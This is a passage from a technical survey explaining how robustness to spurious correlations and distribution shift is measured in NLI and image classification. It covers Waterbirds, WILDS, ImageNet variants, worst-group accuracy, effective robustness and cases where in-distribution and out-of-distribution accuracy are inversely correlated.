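In 2025 and 2026, the most useful of these tests for small and medium-sized fine-tuned models are likely to be ANLI, PAWS, the subsequence and constituent parts of HANS, and changes of source as large as reviews to tweets. Switching between review sites is no longer very informative. Researchers still compare such models under shift. In *Do Student LLMs Inherit OOD Robustness?*, Kannangara and Dutta (2026) trained small models to imitate larger ones on datasets including MultiNLI and SST-2. Their method scored an average of 4.34 points higher than standard imitation training on shifted NLI data.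 The largest language models are a separate case, partly because their training data may include the public test sets.

### When a named shortcut counts as unknown

The papers that introduced HANS and PAWS describe the shortcut each dataset tests, but the correlation behind it still counts as uncharacterised if neither the training method nor its tuning used that description. If a developer designs a loss function that penalises reliance on word overlap and the model then improves on HANS, the result shows that the penalty works on that shortcut, but not that the method would help with one nobody had described.

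Knowledge of the shortcut can also enter through model selection. A developer may train with a general method that never mentions word overlap, try 20 settings, and keep the one with the highest HANS score. Because the developer used HANS to select the model, it is no longer a held-out shift. This matters for the many debiasing methods (those meant to reduce reliance on shortcuts) that researchers have evaluated on HANS.

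Some methods require researchers to decide in advance which kinds of feature should not matter, but not to know which of them is correlated with the label. Kannangara and Dutta, for example, used a language model to rewrite each training example with a different register, sentence structure, vocabulary, capitalisation or length. A gain on a test where register changes would be weaker evidence that the method helps with unknown correlations than a gain on a test of a feature they did not choose to vary.

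Researchers can test a model on a dataset from a different source without identifying a shortcut, but a higher score may have causes other than less reliance on shortcuts. If a new method makes a model trained on product reviews more accurate on tweets, the model may rely less on a correlation specific to reviews. It may also have learned to answer "neutral" more often, which would raise accuracy if neutral texts are more common among tweets, even if the model still used every shortcut.

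## How is robustness measured in object classification?

Researchers test image classifiers for shortcuts with three kinds of dataset. In the first, the dataset's builders know the spurious feature because they added it to the images or labelled it. With the second, researchers train a classifier on images from some styles, sources or places and test it on images from another. The third consists of new test images for ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes that many classifiers are trained on.

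| Design | Examples | What stays fixed | What changes | Does anyone know which correlation moved? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Composed or annotated sets | Waterbirds, CelebA, UrbanCars, Spawrious | Classes and kind of image | How often a named feature occurs with each class | Yes |
| Domain sets | PACS, VLCS, Terra Incognita, most of WILDS | Classes | Style, source, place or time | Usually not |
| ImageNet variants | ImageNet-V2, Sketch, R, A, ObjectNet | All or part of the class list | The images | Usually not |

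### Waterbirds and CelebA

In the Waterbirds training set, Sagawa and colleagues put 95% of each type of bird on its usual background and 5% on the other. The test birds and backgrounds come from the same collections, but each type is split evenly between land and water. They therefore know that the link between bird and background is what changed.

CelebA consists of photographs of celebrities with labels for attributes such as hair colour and gender. Sagawa and colleagues trained a classifier to tell blond hair from dark hair. Only 1,387 of the 162,770 training images show blond men, so gender predicts hair colour. A model trained with ERM reached 94.8% average accuracy, but 41.1% on the worst of the four combinations of hair colour and gender.

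The correlation in CelebA occurs naturally in the photographs, while the one in Waterbirds was created by pasting birds onto backgrounds. This makes CelebA more realistic but harder to interpret, because photographs of men and women also differ in make-up, clothing and hair length. The worst-group accuracy of 41.1% shows that the model fails on one group, but not which of these features it uses.

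### Average accuracy and worst-group accuracy

Average accuracy is the share of all test images that a model classifies correctly. Yazdan Parast, Islam and colleagues (2026), in *HSFM*, write worst-group accuracy as a minimum over the groups g:

worst-group accuracy = min over g of (correct images in g / all images in g)

Suppose a test set of 1,000 images has roughly the same imbalance as the Waterbirds training set.

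| Group | Images | Correct | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landbirds on land | 700 | 693 | 99% |
| Landbirds on water | 40 | 30 | 75% |
| Waterbirds on water | 240 | 228 | 95% |
| Waterbirds on land | 20 | 11 | 55% |
| All | 1,000 | 962 | 96.2% |

The average accuracy is 96.2% and the worst-group accuracy is 55%. Waterbirds on land make up only 2% of the images, so the average would still be 95.1% even if the model misclassified them all.

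The average also depends on the relative sizes of the groups. If all four groups were the same size, the same model would average 81%. To get the 97.3% they reported for Waterbirds, Sagawa and colleagues measured accuracy in each group of the balanced test set, then weighted the groups by their share of the training set. An unweighted average would have been lower.

Worst-group accuracy is noisy when groups are small. If a test set has 20 images of waterbirds on land, one more correct answer raises the accuracy for that group by five points, and the standard error is about 11 points. Sagawa and colleagues balanced the Waterbirds test set to get enough images in the rare groups. They could not do this for CelebA because they had no way to generate more photographs of blond men.

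To find the 55%, an evaluator must know the background of every image. With only class labels, the evaluator would calculate accuracies of 97.7% for landbirds and 91.9% for waterbirds and see no serious problem. Worst-group accuracy therefore measures robustness only to correlations that somebody has suspected and labeled. A model that failed on dark photographs could still have high worst-group accuracy if each of the four groups contained only a few of them.

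The labels used in training can be less exact than those used for scoring. In one CelebA experiment, Sagawa and colleagues replaced the labels for gender, the spurious attribute, with labels for wearing lipstick and four other attributes, such as eyeglasses. Their method, which minimises the loss on the worst group, reached 78.9% worst-group accuracy, compared with 86.7% when it had the gender labels and 37.8% for ERM. They still needed the gender labels to calculate these scores.

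### UrbanCars: two shortcuts at once

Waterbirds and CelebA each test one named correlation. *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* (Li, Evtimov and colleagues, 2022) introduced UrbanCars to test two. The task is to decide whether a car is an urban type, such as a sedan, or a country type, such as a truck. Each image shows a car in the centre, a background such as an alley or a forest road, and a second object such as a fire hydrant or a cow.

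In the training set, the background matches the type of car in 95% of the images, and so does the second object. The two matches are independent, so both match in 90.25% of the images, only one matches in 9.5%, and neither matches in 0.25%, or 20 of the 8,000 images. In the validation and test sets, neither the background nor the second object is correlated with the type of car.

With two shortcuts, the worst group is usually one where both cues are wrong, and its accuracy can stay the same even when a model starts to rely less on one cue and more on the other. Suppose a model has 95% ID accuracy, 80% when only the background is unusual, 85% when only the object is unusual, and 60% when both are. A new training method raises accuracy on unusual backgrounds to 90% but lowers accuracy on unusual objects to 75%. The model now relies less on the background and more on the object, but its worst-group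 accuracy is still 60%.

Li, Evtimov and colleagues therefore report three gaps, each equal to ID accuracy minus accuracy on one kind of unusual image. In the example, the background gap falls from 15 points to 5, the object gap rises from 10 to 20, and the gap for both cues stays at 35. They found that several existing methods also reduce one gap while widening another.

### Spawrious: shortcuts shared between classes

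In *Spawrious*, Lynch, Dovonon and colleagues (2023) used an image generator to make 152,064 pictures of four dog breeds in six kinds of place. A second model captioned each picture, and the researchers discarded those whose captions lacked keywords such as "dog". They wanted a harder test than Waterbirds and CelebA, where earlier work had found that balancing the classes removes most of the difficulty. Spawrious already has equal numbers of each breed.

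In the one-to-one version, each breed has its own usual background, while in the many-to-many version, two breeds share two backgrounds.

| Breed | One-to-one: usual training background | One-to-one: test | Many-to-many: training | Many-to-many: test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bulldog | Desert | Dirt | Dirt, jungle | Snow, beach |
| Dachshund | Jungle | Snow | Dirt, jungle | Snow, beach |
| Labrador | Dirt | Desert | Snow, beach | Dirt, jungle |
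| Corgi | Snow | Jungle | Snow, beach | Dirt, jungle |

The one-to-one training data are split into two environments. Each breed's usual background appears in 97% of its images in one environment and 87% in the other, and the remaining images show a beach, whatever the breed. A method that compares the environments can detect that the link between breed and background varies in strength. In the test set, every background appears with a different breed than it usually did in training, so a model that used only the background would score 0%.

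In the many-to-many version, the background narrows the choice to two breeds, and the model must use the dog's appearance to choose between them. A model that uses both cues can classify all the training images correctly, but it would score 0% on the test set, where each breed appears only on backgrounds that were paired with other breeds in training.

Lynch and colleagues chose the easy, medium and hard combinations based on how well ERM did on them, and gave no theoretical reason for the differences in difficulty. A small network trained with ERM scored between 47.0% and 72.5% on the six test sets, where guessing gives 25%, so it must have relied at least partly on the dogs themselves.

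### Hiding the group labels

Researchers simulate an unidentified correlation by hiding the group labels from the training method. The test is stricter if they also remove the labels from the validation data, which they use to choose hyperparameters and decide when to stop training. *Change is Hard* (2023) distinguishes between tests where the labels are available for both training and validation, for validation only, and for neither.

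Many methods belong to the middle setting, in which researchers train several versions of a model without group labels, then keep the one with the best worst-group accuracy on the validation set. One example is Just Train Twice, which gives extra weight to the examples a first model got wrong. Alavi lists it among the methods that need group labels for training or validation.

The accuracy measure used to select a model can matter as much as the training method. Sagawa and colleagues trained CelebA classifiers to minimise the loss on the worst group, meaning the group with the highest loss. They used three kinds of regularisation (measures that limit how closely a model fits its training data). The version with the highest average test accuracy, 94.7%, had a worst-group accuracy of 41.1%. The version with the lowest average, 91.8%, had the best worst-group accuracy, 88.3%. A developer who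 could see only average accuracy would probably have chosen the first version.

Without validation labels, the developer can still select the model with the best accuracy on its worst class. In the worked example, that accuracy is 91.9%, which gives little indication of the 55%. Withholding the validation labels therefore makes the test stricter and closer to the situation of a developer who does not know what the spurious feature is.

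Even then, the validation images can reveal the correlation. The Waterbirds validation set is balanced like the test set, so half of its waterbirds are on land. On this set, the model in the example would get only 75% of waterbirds right, and the developer would notice a problem without group labels. Sagawa and colleagues point out that an ordinary validation set would be a random part of the training data, with the same imbalance.

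Yazdan Parast and colleagues' method trains without group labels, but it searches the validation set for the highest-loss images in each class and adjusts the model to do better on them. If it uses the standard Waterbirds validation set, half of the images it searches break the correlation, compared with 5% of the training images. A developer who doesn't know the correlation could not build a balanced set like this. The strictest simulation therefore withholds the validation set's group labels and keeps the training set's imbalance in the validation set.

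### Changes of style, source and place

Domain sets do not require anyone to name a spurious feature. Researchers divide the images into domains by a property that is easy to record, train on some domains and test on another. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020), in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, collected seven such datasets in a suite called DomainBed. Three of them are common in studies of object classification:

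- *PACS* has seven classes of object in four styles: photographs, art paintings, cartoons and sketches.
- *VLCS* has five classes, with photographs from four older research datasets.
- *Terra Incognita* has ten classes of wildlife, photographed by automatic cameras at four locations.

Average out-of-distribution (OOD) accuracy is the share of OOD test images classified correctly. DomainBed measures it on one hidden domain at a time, after training on the others, and averages the results. With empirical risk minimisation (ERM), the average was 85.7% on the PACS dataset and 77.4% on VLCS, level with or slightly above the best earlier results for specialised methods.

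The averages combine very different scores. On PACS, accuracy was 97.8% when the hidden domain was photographs and 78.0% when it was cartoons. The network had been pretrained on ImageNet photographs, so photographs were not really new to it. On VLCS, scores ranged from 63.3% to 97.6% across the four hidden sources.

A domain set does not identify which correlation changed. Sketches lack the colours, textures and backgrounds of photographs, and a model may have relied on any of them. Some of the loss in accuracy may not involve a shortcut, because a sketch can leave out details that even a good classifier needs. The later study by Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, uses the 3,929 PACS sketches as a single OOD test set, as many studies do.

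### WILDS and the ID-OOD gap

*WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) collects ten datasets with shifts that occur in practice. Four of the datasets involve classifying images. One of these, iWildCam, has 203,029 photographs from 323 wildlife cameras, and the test photographs come from cameras that are not in the training set. A new camera changes the lighting, angle, vegetation and proportions of different animals all at once.

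The ID-OOD gap is a model's performance on ID data minus its performance on OOD data. Koh and colleagues warn that the gap can mislead if the OOD images are simply harder. For example, one of their datasets is for finding heads of wheat in photographs of fields, with training images from Europe and test images from North America. Wheat grows more densely in some regions, and dense wheat is harder to count.

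Suppose a model trained in Europe scores 80% there and 60% in North America. If a model trained on both regions scores 65% in North America, the change of region accounts for about five points of the 20-point gap, and the rest is because the North American images are harder to classify. Koh and colleagues therefore measured ID performance, where they could, by training a model on a mixture of both distributions and testing it on the OOD data.

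| Dataset | Task and shift | Measure | ID | OOD | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| iWildCam | Animal species, new cameras | Macro F1 | 47.0 | 31.0 | 16.0 |
| Camelyon17 | Tumour or normal tissue, new hospital | Accuracy | 93.2% | 70.3% | 22.9 |
| RxRx1 | Genetic treatment of cells, new experiments | Accuracy | 39.8% | 29.9% | 9.9 |
| FMoW | Land use in satellite images, later years | Worst-region accuracy | 48.6% | 32.3% | 16.3 |

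Macro F1 averages a score for each species, so rare species count as much as common ones. The figures for RxRx1 and FMoW use the mixed training described above, while those for iWildCam and Camelyon17 compare scores on different images. The difference in images matters less for iWildCam, where the researchers randomly assigned hundreds of cameras to training and test sets, than for Camelyon17, which has only five hospitals. The Camelyon17 score also had a standard deviation of 6.4 points across training runs.

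FMoW uses worst-group accuracy without a named spurious feature. Its groups are regions of the world, determined by each image's location. A low score means that the model does badly in one region, but the cause could be a shortcut, a shortage of training images or buildings that are harder to recognise.

Koh and colleagues included in WILDS only shifts that greatly reduced performance. They left out others, such as recognising objects from a car in new locations, because accuracy hardly changed. Like the BOSS suite for text, WILDS therefore overstates how much a typical change of source would harm a model.

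### New images for ImageNet's classes

Several research groups have built alternative test sets for ImageNet classifiers.

| Test set | Images | ImageNet classes |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-V2 | New photographs, collected by a procedure as close as possible to the original | 1,000 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | Black-and-white sketches | 1,000 |
| ImageNet-R | Paintings, sculptures and other renditions | 200 |
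| ImageNet-A | Unaltered photographs that an older network, ResNet-50, misclassified | 200 |
| ObjectNet | Household objects photographed in unusual positions, from varied angles and in varied rooms | 113 |

ImageNet-V2 was designed to match the original ImageNet test set, yet classifiers score lower on it. ImageNet-A contains only images that a particular model misclassified, so it has the same selection effect as Adversarial NLI. The features that vary in ObjectNet were chosen, so more is known about its shift than about the shifts in the other four sets.

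An evaluator should compare ImageNet-R scores with scores on ordinary photographs from the same 200 classes, because choosing among 200 classes is easier than choosing among 1,000. Li, Evtimov and colleagues make this comparison and treat the difference in scores as a measure of reliance on texture. But a painting or sculpture also differs from a photograph in colour, background and shape, so a drop on ImageNet-R may not come from reliance on texture.

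They also found a shortcut that other researchers had missed in over a decade of work with ImageNet. Many training images in the class "carton" have a watermark in Chinese characters across the middle, and models had learned to associate the watermark with cartons. None of the carton images in ImageNet's validation set has the watermark, so ordinary testing did not reveal the shortcut.

The researchers then added a similar watermark to every validation image and called the result ImageNet-W. ResNet-50's accuracy fell from 76.1% to 49.4%, and the models they tested lost an average of 10.7 points. On images of cartons, accuracy rose by an average of 26.7 points. No worst-group score could have included this correlation before it was characterised, but anyone can now test for it with ImageNet-W.

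### Benchmarks for models trained on web-scale data

A test set that is OOD for one model may not be OOD for another. ImageNet-C, a widely used set of ImageNet photographs altered with blur, noise and other damage, was OOD for models trained only on clean photographs. Many newer models train on web collections such as LAION, which contains hundreds of millions to billions of images, including plenty of blurred ones. *LAION-C* (Li, Klein et al., 2025) argues that a high score on ImageNet-C may therefore show only that a model has seen similar damage in training.

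LAION-C uses six artificial distortions that should be rare on the web, each with five levels of intensity. It applies them to 273 images from each of 16 broad classes, such as "bird" and "chair", which gives more than 130,000 images. On a standard measure of the distance between image collections, LAION-C is about 70 from LAION, and ImageNet-C is about 40 from it.

To check that the distorted images were still recognisable, they tested a large model trained on LAION and ImageNet, then trained it further on images with the same distortions.

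| Distortion | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|
| Mosaic of small pictures | 45.2% | 80.6% |
| Bent vertical lines | 51.2% | 93.6% |
| Digital glitches | 69.8% | 96.8% |
| Checkerboard of light and dark | 88.2% | 97.8% |
| Overlaid geometric shapes | 64.4% | 89.8% |
| Stickers of other images | 24.6% | 67.4% |
| None | 99.8% | 99.2% |

Missing information therefore does not fully explain the model's low initial scores. Li, Klein and colleagues also tested 19 people in a laboratory. The best of 58 vision models roughly matched the best person on the mosaics, lines and glitches, and did far better on the other three distortions. But people beat every model on the strongest vertical lines.

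LAION-C mostly tests whether a model can recognise a damaged image, not whether it relies on a spurious correlation. The mosaics and stickers come closest to testing for such reliance, because they add small pictures that can mislead a model relying only on local details. But nobody has established that those details predicted the class in LAION.

*OODBench* (Lin, Bai and colleagues, 2026) is a newer benchmark for vision-language models, which answer questions about images in words. Developers often do not publish these models' training data, so an evaluator cannot check directly whether a test image is unfamiliar to the model. *OODBench* instead looks for common objects that are unimportant to the scene or have an unusual form, on the assumption that such cases get little attention in training.

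To find them, the researchers ran models that score how well an image matches a description. The researchers put cases where every model failed to recognise an object that was present in a hard set of about 18,000, and cases where the models disagreed in a simpler set of about 22,000. People then checked the selection. The tests begin with yes-or-no questions and go on to counting and reasoning.

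All ten vision-language models that Lin, Bai and colleagues evaluated did worse on these cases than on ordinary ones. As with ImageNet-A, part of the drop comes from how the cases were selected, since an object that several models miss is likely to be hard for another model. Lin, Bai and colleagues report that the selected cases have negligible overlap in meaning with the training data of open models. This supports calling the cases out-of-distribution, but it does not show that a spurious correlation caused the errors. A small object at the edge of a picture, for example, may be difficult because little of it is visible.

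## Do models that do better on familiar data also do better under shift?

One model's score on a shifted test set is hard to interpret by itself, so researchers also compare many models on the same two test sets, one in-distribution (ID) and one out-of-distribution (OOD). They plot each model's OOD accuracy against its ID accuracy. In the first large studies, the points sloped upwards so regularly that ID accuracy almost determined OOD accuracy. The points would tend to slope downwards if models often gained ID accuracy by learning harmful shortcuts.

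### Accuracy on the line

Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, tested 204 ImageNet classifiers, including 78 standard models with no special technique to improve robustness. All 78 did worse on ImageNet-V2 than on ImageNet, but a line fitted to their ImageNet accuracy predicted their ImageNet-V2 accuracy almost perfectly. For ObjectNet, the fitted line accounted for 95% of the variation in their accuracy.

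*Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021) extended the comparison to more datasets and over 3,000 models, from modern neural networks to older methods such as random forests. In the table, R² is the share of the variation in OOD performance that the line accounts for, after a rescaling explained below.

| Training data | OOD test set | Models | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10.2, a reproduction of its test set | 1,060 | 0.997 |
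| CIFAR-10 | CINIC-10, with images from ImageNet | 949 | 0.991 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10 images with artificial fog | 790 | 0.990 |
| ImageNet | ImageNet-V2 | 219 | 0.996 |
| FMoW (satellite images) | Later years, worst region | 162 | 0.984 |
| iWildCam, pretrained models | New cameras | 66 | 0.881 |
| iWildCam, models trained from scratch | New cameras | 63 | 0.536 |

On CIFAR-10, training a model for longer, giving it more data or changing its size moved it along the line but not off it.

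The pattern had exceptions from the start. On Camelyon17, a tumour dataset whose OOD test comes from a new hospital, models with 95% ID accuracy scored anywhere from about 50%, which is chance, to 95% on that test. On ImageNet-A, which is made of images that ResNet-50 got wrong, the plot of OOD against ID accuracy was a bent line, as one might expect. Taori and colleagues found that models less accurate than ResNet-50 scored close to chance on ImageNet-A. Above that level, each extra point on ImageNet came with at least eight points on ImageNet-A.

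### Why the accuracies are rescaled

Accuracy cannot exceed 100%, so a straight line on a plot of raw accuracies can hold only over a limited range. Miller and colleagues therefore converted each accuracy to its probit. The probit of an accuracy p is the value that a normally distributed variable with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 falls below with probability p. An accuracy of 50% has a probit of 0, 84% about 1, and 97.7% about 2. The scale stretches the region near 100%, where a small gain in accuracy removes a large share of the remaining errors. Taori and colleagues used the logit, ln(p/(1 − p)), which has a similar effect.

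Suppose the trend passes through two points: 65% OOD accuracy at 80% ID accuracy, and 71% at 85%. On the probit scale, the line through them is

probit(OOD) = 0.86 · probit(ID) − 0.34

| ID accuracy | Probit of ID accuracy | Predicted probit of OOD accuracy | Predicted OOD accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.84 | 0.39 | 65% |
| 85% | 1.04 | 0.55 | 71% |
| 90% | 1.28 | 0.76 | 78% |
| 95% | 1.64 | 1.08 | 86% |
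| 99% | 2.33 | 1.67 | 95% |

The trend in raw accuracies curves upwards. A five-point gain in ID accuracy comes with a gain of six points in OOD accuracy at the lower end of the table, and eight points when ID accuracy rises from 90% to 95%.

Miller and colleagues also offered a simple model in which accuracies fall on a straight line after the probit transform. The inputs in each of two classes follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ in every direction, centred on μ for one class and −μ for the other. A linear classifier with weights θ then has accuracy Φ(θ·μ / (σ‖θ‖)). The probit is the inverse of Φ, so the probit of the classifier's ID accuracy is θ·μ / (σ‖θ‖).

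Now let the shift multiply the class centres by α, multiply the spread by γ, and move the centres some distance in a random direction. In a space with many dimensions, a random direction is almost perpendicular to θ, so the last change has little effect on the classifier. What remains is

probit(OOD) ≈ (α/γ) · probit(ID)

The ratio α/γ does not depend on θ, so accurate and inaccurate classifiers lie close to the same line.

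The derivation requires the direction of the shift to be independent of the models. Miller and colleagues note that the linear relationship can break down if an adversary who knows the models chooses the direction. A reversed spurious correlation can have the same effect without an adversary, because it changes a feature the models learned to use. The relationship can also fail if the shift changes the shape of the data's spread. When Miller and colleagues added ordinary random noise to CIFAR-10 images, the linear fit had an R² of 0.44, compared with 0.93 when the noise varied in the same directions as the images.

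### Effective robustness

If OOD accuracy normally rises with ID accuracy, a higher OOD score may only mean that the model is better in general. Taori and colleagues defined effective robustness to separate the two. Let β(x) be the OOD accuracy that the baseline trend predicts at ID accuracy x. For a model f,

effective robustness of f = OOD accuracy of f − β(ID accuracy of f)

Suppose a model on the trend above has 80% ID accuracy and 65% OOD accuracy. A new training method raises these to 85% and 71%. OOD accuracy has risen six points, but the trend predicts 71% OOD accuracy at 85% ID accuracy, so the model's effective robustness is still zero. A method that left ID accuracy at 80% and raised OOD accuracy to 68% would gain only three points, but all three would be effective robustness.

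Effective robustness can also rise when a change makes a model much worse. Miller and colleagues describe a classifier that answers at random on some share of its inputs. If the model with 85% ID and 71% OOD accuracy guesses on half its inputs in a ten-class task, its accuracies fall to 47.5% and 40.5%. The trend predicts about 35% OOD accuracy at that ID accuracy, so the model gains almost six points of effective robustness. To guard against such cases, Taori and colleagues also report relative robustness, which is the change in OOD accuracy from the original model to the modified one. In this example it is −30.5 points.

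The two measures also diverged in practice. Taori and colleagues tested models trained to resist small, deliberate changes to an image's pixels on the worst frame from each short stretch of video. These models averaged 6.7 points of effective robustness. But among ResNet-50 networks, their average relative robustness was −8.5 points, which means they were less accurate on the worst frames, on average, than ordinary ResNet-50s.

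Most robustness techniques in the study gave little or no effective robustness on the natural shifts. The main exception was training on much more data, but this did not help consistently. One network trained on 300 million images dropped 7.5 points on ImageNet-V2 instead of the expected 8.6, while another trained on the same images scored slightly below the trend.

### How the baseline affects the result

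Effective robustness depends on which models define the trend and which test set counts as ID. Both are hard to choose when the models have different training data. *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data* (Shi, Carlini and colleagues, 2023) compared two groups of models, using ImageNet-V2 as the OOD test set. One group was trained on ImageNet. The other group, CLIP models, learned to match pictures with captions from 15 million captioned images in the YFCC collection. When ImageNet was the ID test set, the YFCC models mostly lay above the ImageNet models' trend and looked more robust. When held-out YFCC images were used instead, the ImageNet models looked more robust.

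A model tends to score lower on an ID test set that does not match its training data. The trend line then predicts a low OOD accuracy, which the model easily exceeds. Shi and colleagues corrected for this by predicting OOD accuracy from accuracy on both ID test sets, fitting a plane instead of a line.

| CLIP models trained on | Effective robustness, ImageNet as the only ID test | Effective robustness, both ID tests |
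|---|---|---|
| YFCC | 2.6 points | 0.8 points |
| LAION | 6.0 points | 0.0 points |

These are averages over four OOD test sets. The correction requires knowing every model's training data, which developers of large models often keep private. It also assumes that the OOD test sets are still unfamiliar to models trained on huge web collections.

Whether robustness appears to rise or fall can also depend on the formula. Some researchers divide OOD accuracy by ID accuracy instead of subtracting the OOD accuracy predicted from ID accuracy. *What Does Attention Transfer Transfer?* (2026) compares the two methods on image models trained to imitate another network's attention patterns. The ratio rose as training progressed (correlation +0.98), while the distance from a trend fitted to the study's 24 final models fell (correlation −0.56). OOD accuracy had improved, but more slowly than the trend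 predicted from the ID gains. The 24 models all had ID accuracies between 82.5% and 89.3%, which is too narrow a range to estimate a trend reliably, so we can't tell from either correlation whether the later models were more robust.

Text researchers also control for ID performance. *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?* (2025) tests whether language models that do well on one shifted NLI test set also do well on another. It first removes the effect of ID performance, since two OOD scores could otherwise rise together only because some models are better in general.

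### The case for improving ordinary accuracy

The trend supports improving ordinary accuracy as a way to improve accuracy under shift. Developers can measure ID accuracy easily, without guessing what the shift will be. If models often raised their ID accuracy with shortcuts that fail elsewhere, the models with the highest ID accuracy should often do worst under shift, which seems inconsistent with the trend. Salaudeen and colleagues note that researchers commonly take the upward trend as evidence that such spurious correlations are rare in practice. Their paper also reports subsets of OOD data on which the trend reverses.

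The broadest evidence that models with higher in-distribution (ID) accuracy also do better out of distribution (OOD) came from Wenzel, Simon-Gabriel and colleagues (2022), in *Assaying Out-Of-Distribution Generalization in Transfer Learning*. They fine-tuned more than 31,000 image networks and compared them on 172 pairs of ID and OOD datasets. OOD accuracy rose along a clear line with ID accuracy on only some of the pairs, but no pair showed a falling line. ID accuracy predicted OOD accuracy better than the other ID measures they tried, including how well a model's confidence matched its accuracy and how well it resisted adversarial changes. They concluded that maximising ID accuracy was still a good way to maximise OOD accuracy.

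Results for more recent models fit this account. *CNS-Bench* (2025), a benchmark that alters images by gradually increasing amounts, finds that larger classifiers lose less accuracy under shift, but that size gives no advantage after controlling for ID accuracy. In one model family, the remaining correlation between size and OOD accuracy was −0.36.

Miller and colleagues limited their conclusions to shifts where the linear trend between in-distribution and out-of-distribution performance holds, and they said researchers should not work only on in-distribution performance.

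The inference that shortcuts are rare is weaker than the recommendation, because models that rely on a shortcut can also produce a rising line. In the two-feature example, the core feature is right 80% of the time and the spurious feature 95% of the time in ID data. If a series of models follows the spurious feature on a growing share of inputs and the core feature on the rest, their ID accuracy rises from 80% to 95%. On a test set where the spurious feature is right 90% of the time, their OOD accuracy rises from 80% to 90%, and the points lie exactly on a rising line with the pure shortcut model at the top. On a test set where the spurious feature is right half the time, their OOD accuracy falls from 80% to 50%. A rising line therefore indicates that the shift did not make the shortcut harmful, but the models may still rely on one. Salaudeen and colleagues argue that benchmarks with such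 a line are misspecified for this reason.

### Falling lines on Camelyon17

Teney, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, suspected that falling lines also occur on real data and that earlier studies had missed them. They started with ten DenseNet-121 networks that the makers of the Camelyon17 dataset had trained on it from different random seeds. They froze every layer except the last, a linear classifier that turns the network's features into an answer, and retrained that layer from scratch with ten new seeds for one to ten epochs (passes through the data). This gave 1,000 models trained by empirical risk minimisation (ERM).

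In-distribution (ID) accuracy varied little among models built on the same frozen network. Within that range, out-of-distribution (OOD) accuracy usually fell as ID accuracy rose. Most of this pattern came from differences in the number of training epochs, and the retraining seed made little difference.

To cover a wider range, Teney and colleagues trained last layers in sets of 24 and penalised them for being alike. The training loss was

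classification loss + λ · diversity loss

The diversity loss uses each classifier's input gradient, which describes how its strongest output responds to small changes in the features. For every training image, the method takes the dot product of the gradients for each pair of classifiers. This product is large when both classifiers respond to the same features, so lowering the loss pushes them towards different features. The method uses no information about which features are spurious. The researchers chose λ = 10 and 24 copies because these settings gave a wide range of ID accuracies.

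The patterns in these sets were much clearer. On several of the frozen networks, OOD accuracy rose with ID accuracy up to a point and then fell. Some models with lower ID accuracy did better at the new hospital than any ERM model built on the same network.

The evidence has limits. The patterns were clearer on some of the ten networks than on others, and the researchers had to enlarge some plots to see them. They diversified only the last layer because the method needed too much compute to apply to whole networks. The trade-off also applies only to this set of models, not to the task itself. Teney and colleagues point out that the best methods on Camelyon17 use additional knowledge of the task to exceed both the highest ID and the highest OOD accuracy in this set.

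### Five further datasets

Teney and colleagues then tested five more datasets, this time without the diversity method. They trained models with ERM and standard alternatives, such as balancing the classes, and recorded ID and OOD performance after every epoch. The appendix to *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets* reports inverse patterns of varying strength on four of the five.

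| Dataset | Task | OOD measure | Pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildTime-arXiv | Assign abstracts of research papers to 172 subjects | Accuracy in another period | Clear trade-off |
| Waterbirds | Tell waterbirds from landbirds | Worst-group accuracy | Inverse |
| CivilComments | Detect toxic online comments | Worst-group accuracy | Trade-off with fine-tuning, minimal with a frozen network |
| WildTime-Yearbook | Classify portraits as male or female | Accuracy in another period | Mostly rising, with a small trade-off among the best models |
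| WildTime-MIMIC | Predict readmission to hospital | Ranking quality in another period | Mostly rising |

The abstracts add the strongest support to the Camelyon17 result, because their shift is an ordinary change in time period and the trade-off appeared both within and between training methods. The trade-off on Waterbirds is less surprising, because a model that relies less on the background can gain worst-group accuracy while losing ID accuracy.

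Label errors can also reverse the trend, so that models with higher ID accuracy have lower OOD accuracy. In *Accuracy on the wrong line*, Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) trained more than 400 networks on FMoW-CS, an existing version of the FMoW satellite images in which the region is correlated with the label. Without label errors, ID and OOD accuracy rose together. They then introduced label errors with probability 0.5. Among networks that fitted the noisy training labels perfectly, higher ID accuracy went with lower OOD accuracy. Among those that did not, for instance because training stopped early, the trend was still upwards but weaker.

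Their explanation is that a model can memorise wrong labels only by using features unrelated to the task. Each of these features has little effect on ID data, but their effects can add up when a shift changes many of them together. In a simulation with linear models, more training data raised ID accuracy with or without label errors, but lowered OOD accuracy when there were errors. In Sanyal and colleagues' image experiments, a spurious correlation alone did not make OOD accuracy fall as ID accuracy rose. On Waterbirds, this pattern can occur without added label errors, at least when the OOD score is worst-group accuracy.

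### What earlier studies may have missed

Teney and colleagues argue that earlier studies compared too narrow a range of models to find cases where accuracy under shift falls as in-distribution (ID) accuracy rises. These studies often varied the architecture, but different architectures trained in the same way can learn similar features. The studies also tended to train every model for a fixed, large number of epochs, or to keep only the models with the best ID accuracy, which removes the models that would show a trade-off.

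Teney and colleagues replotted their own Camelyon17 results, keeping only the ERM models trained for ten epochs and putting all ten frozen networks on one plot. The downward trends were no longer visible, because differences between the frozen networks were large enough to hide the trend within each one. The points instead formed a vertical line like the one Wenzel and colleagues had reported.

The demonstration shows, on one dataset, that the usual study design can miss a pattern in which OOD accuracy falls as ID accuracy rises. It does not show how many of the 172 dataset pairs have this pattern undetected, and Teney and colleagues say the frequency is difficult to estimate. They found more cases in other researchers' results, including three NLI benchmarks where ID and OOD accuracy moved in opposite directions. BERT models trained from different seeds also had similar scores on MultiNLI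 but widely different scores on HANS, which form a vertical line when HANS scores are plotted against MultiNLI scores.

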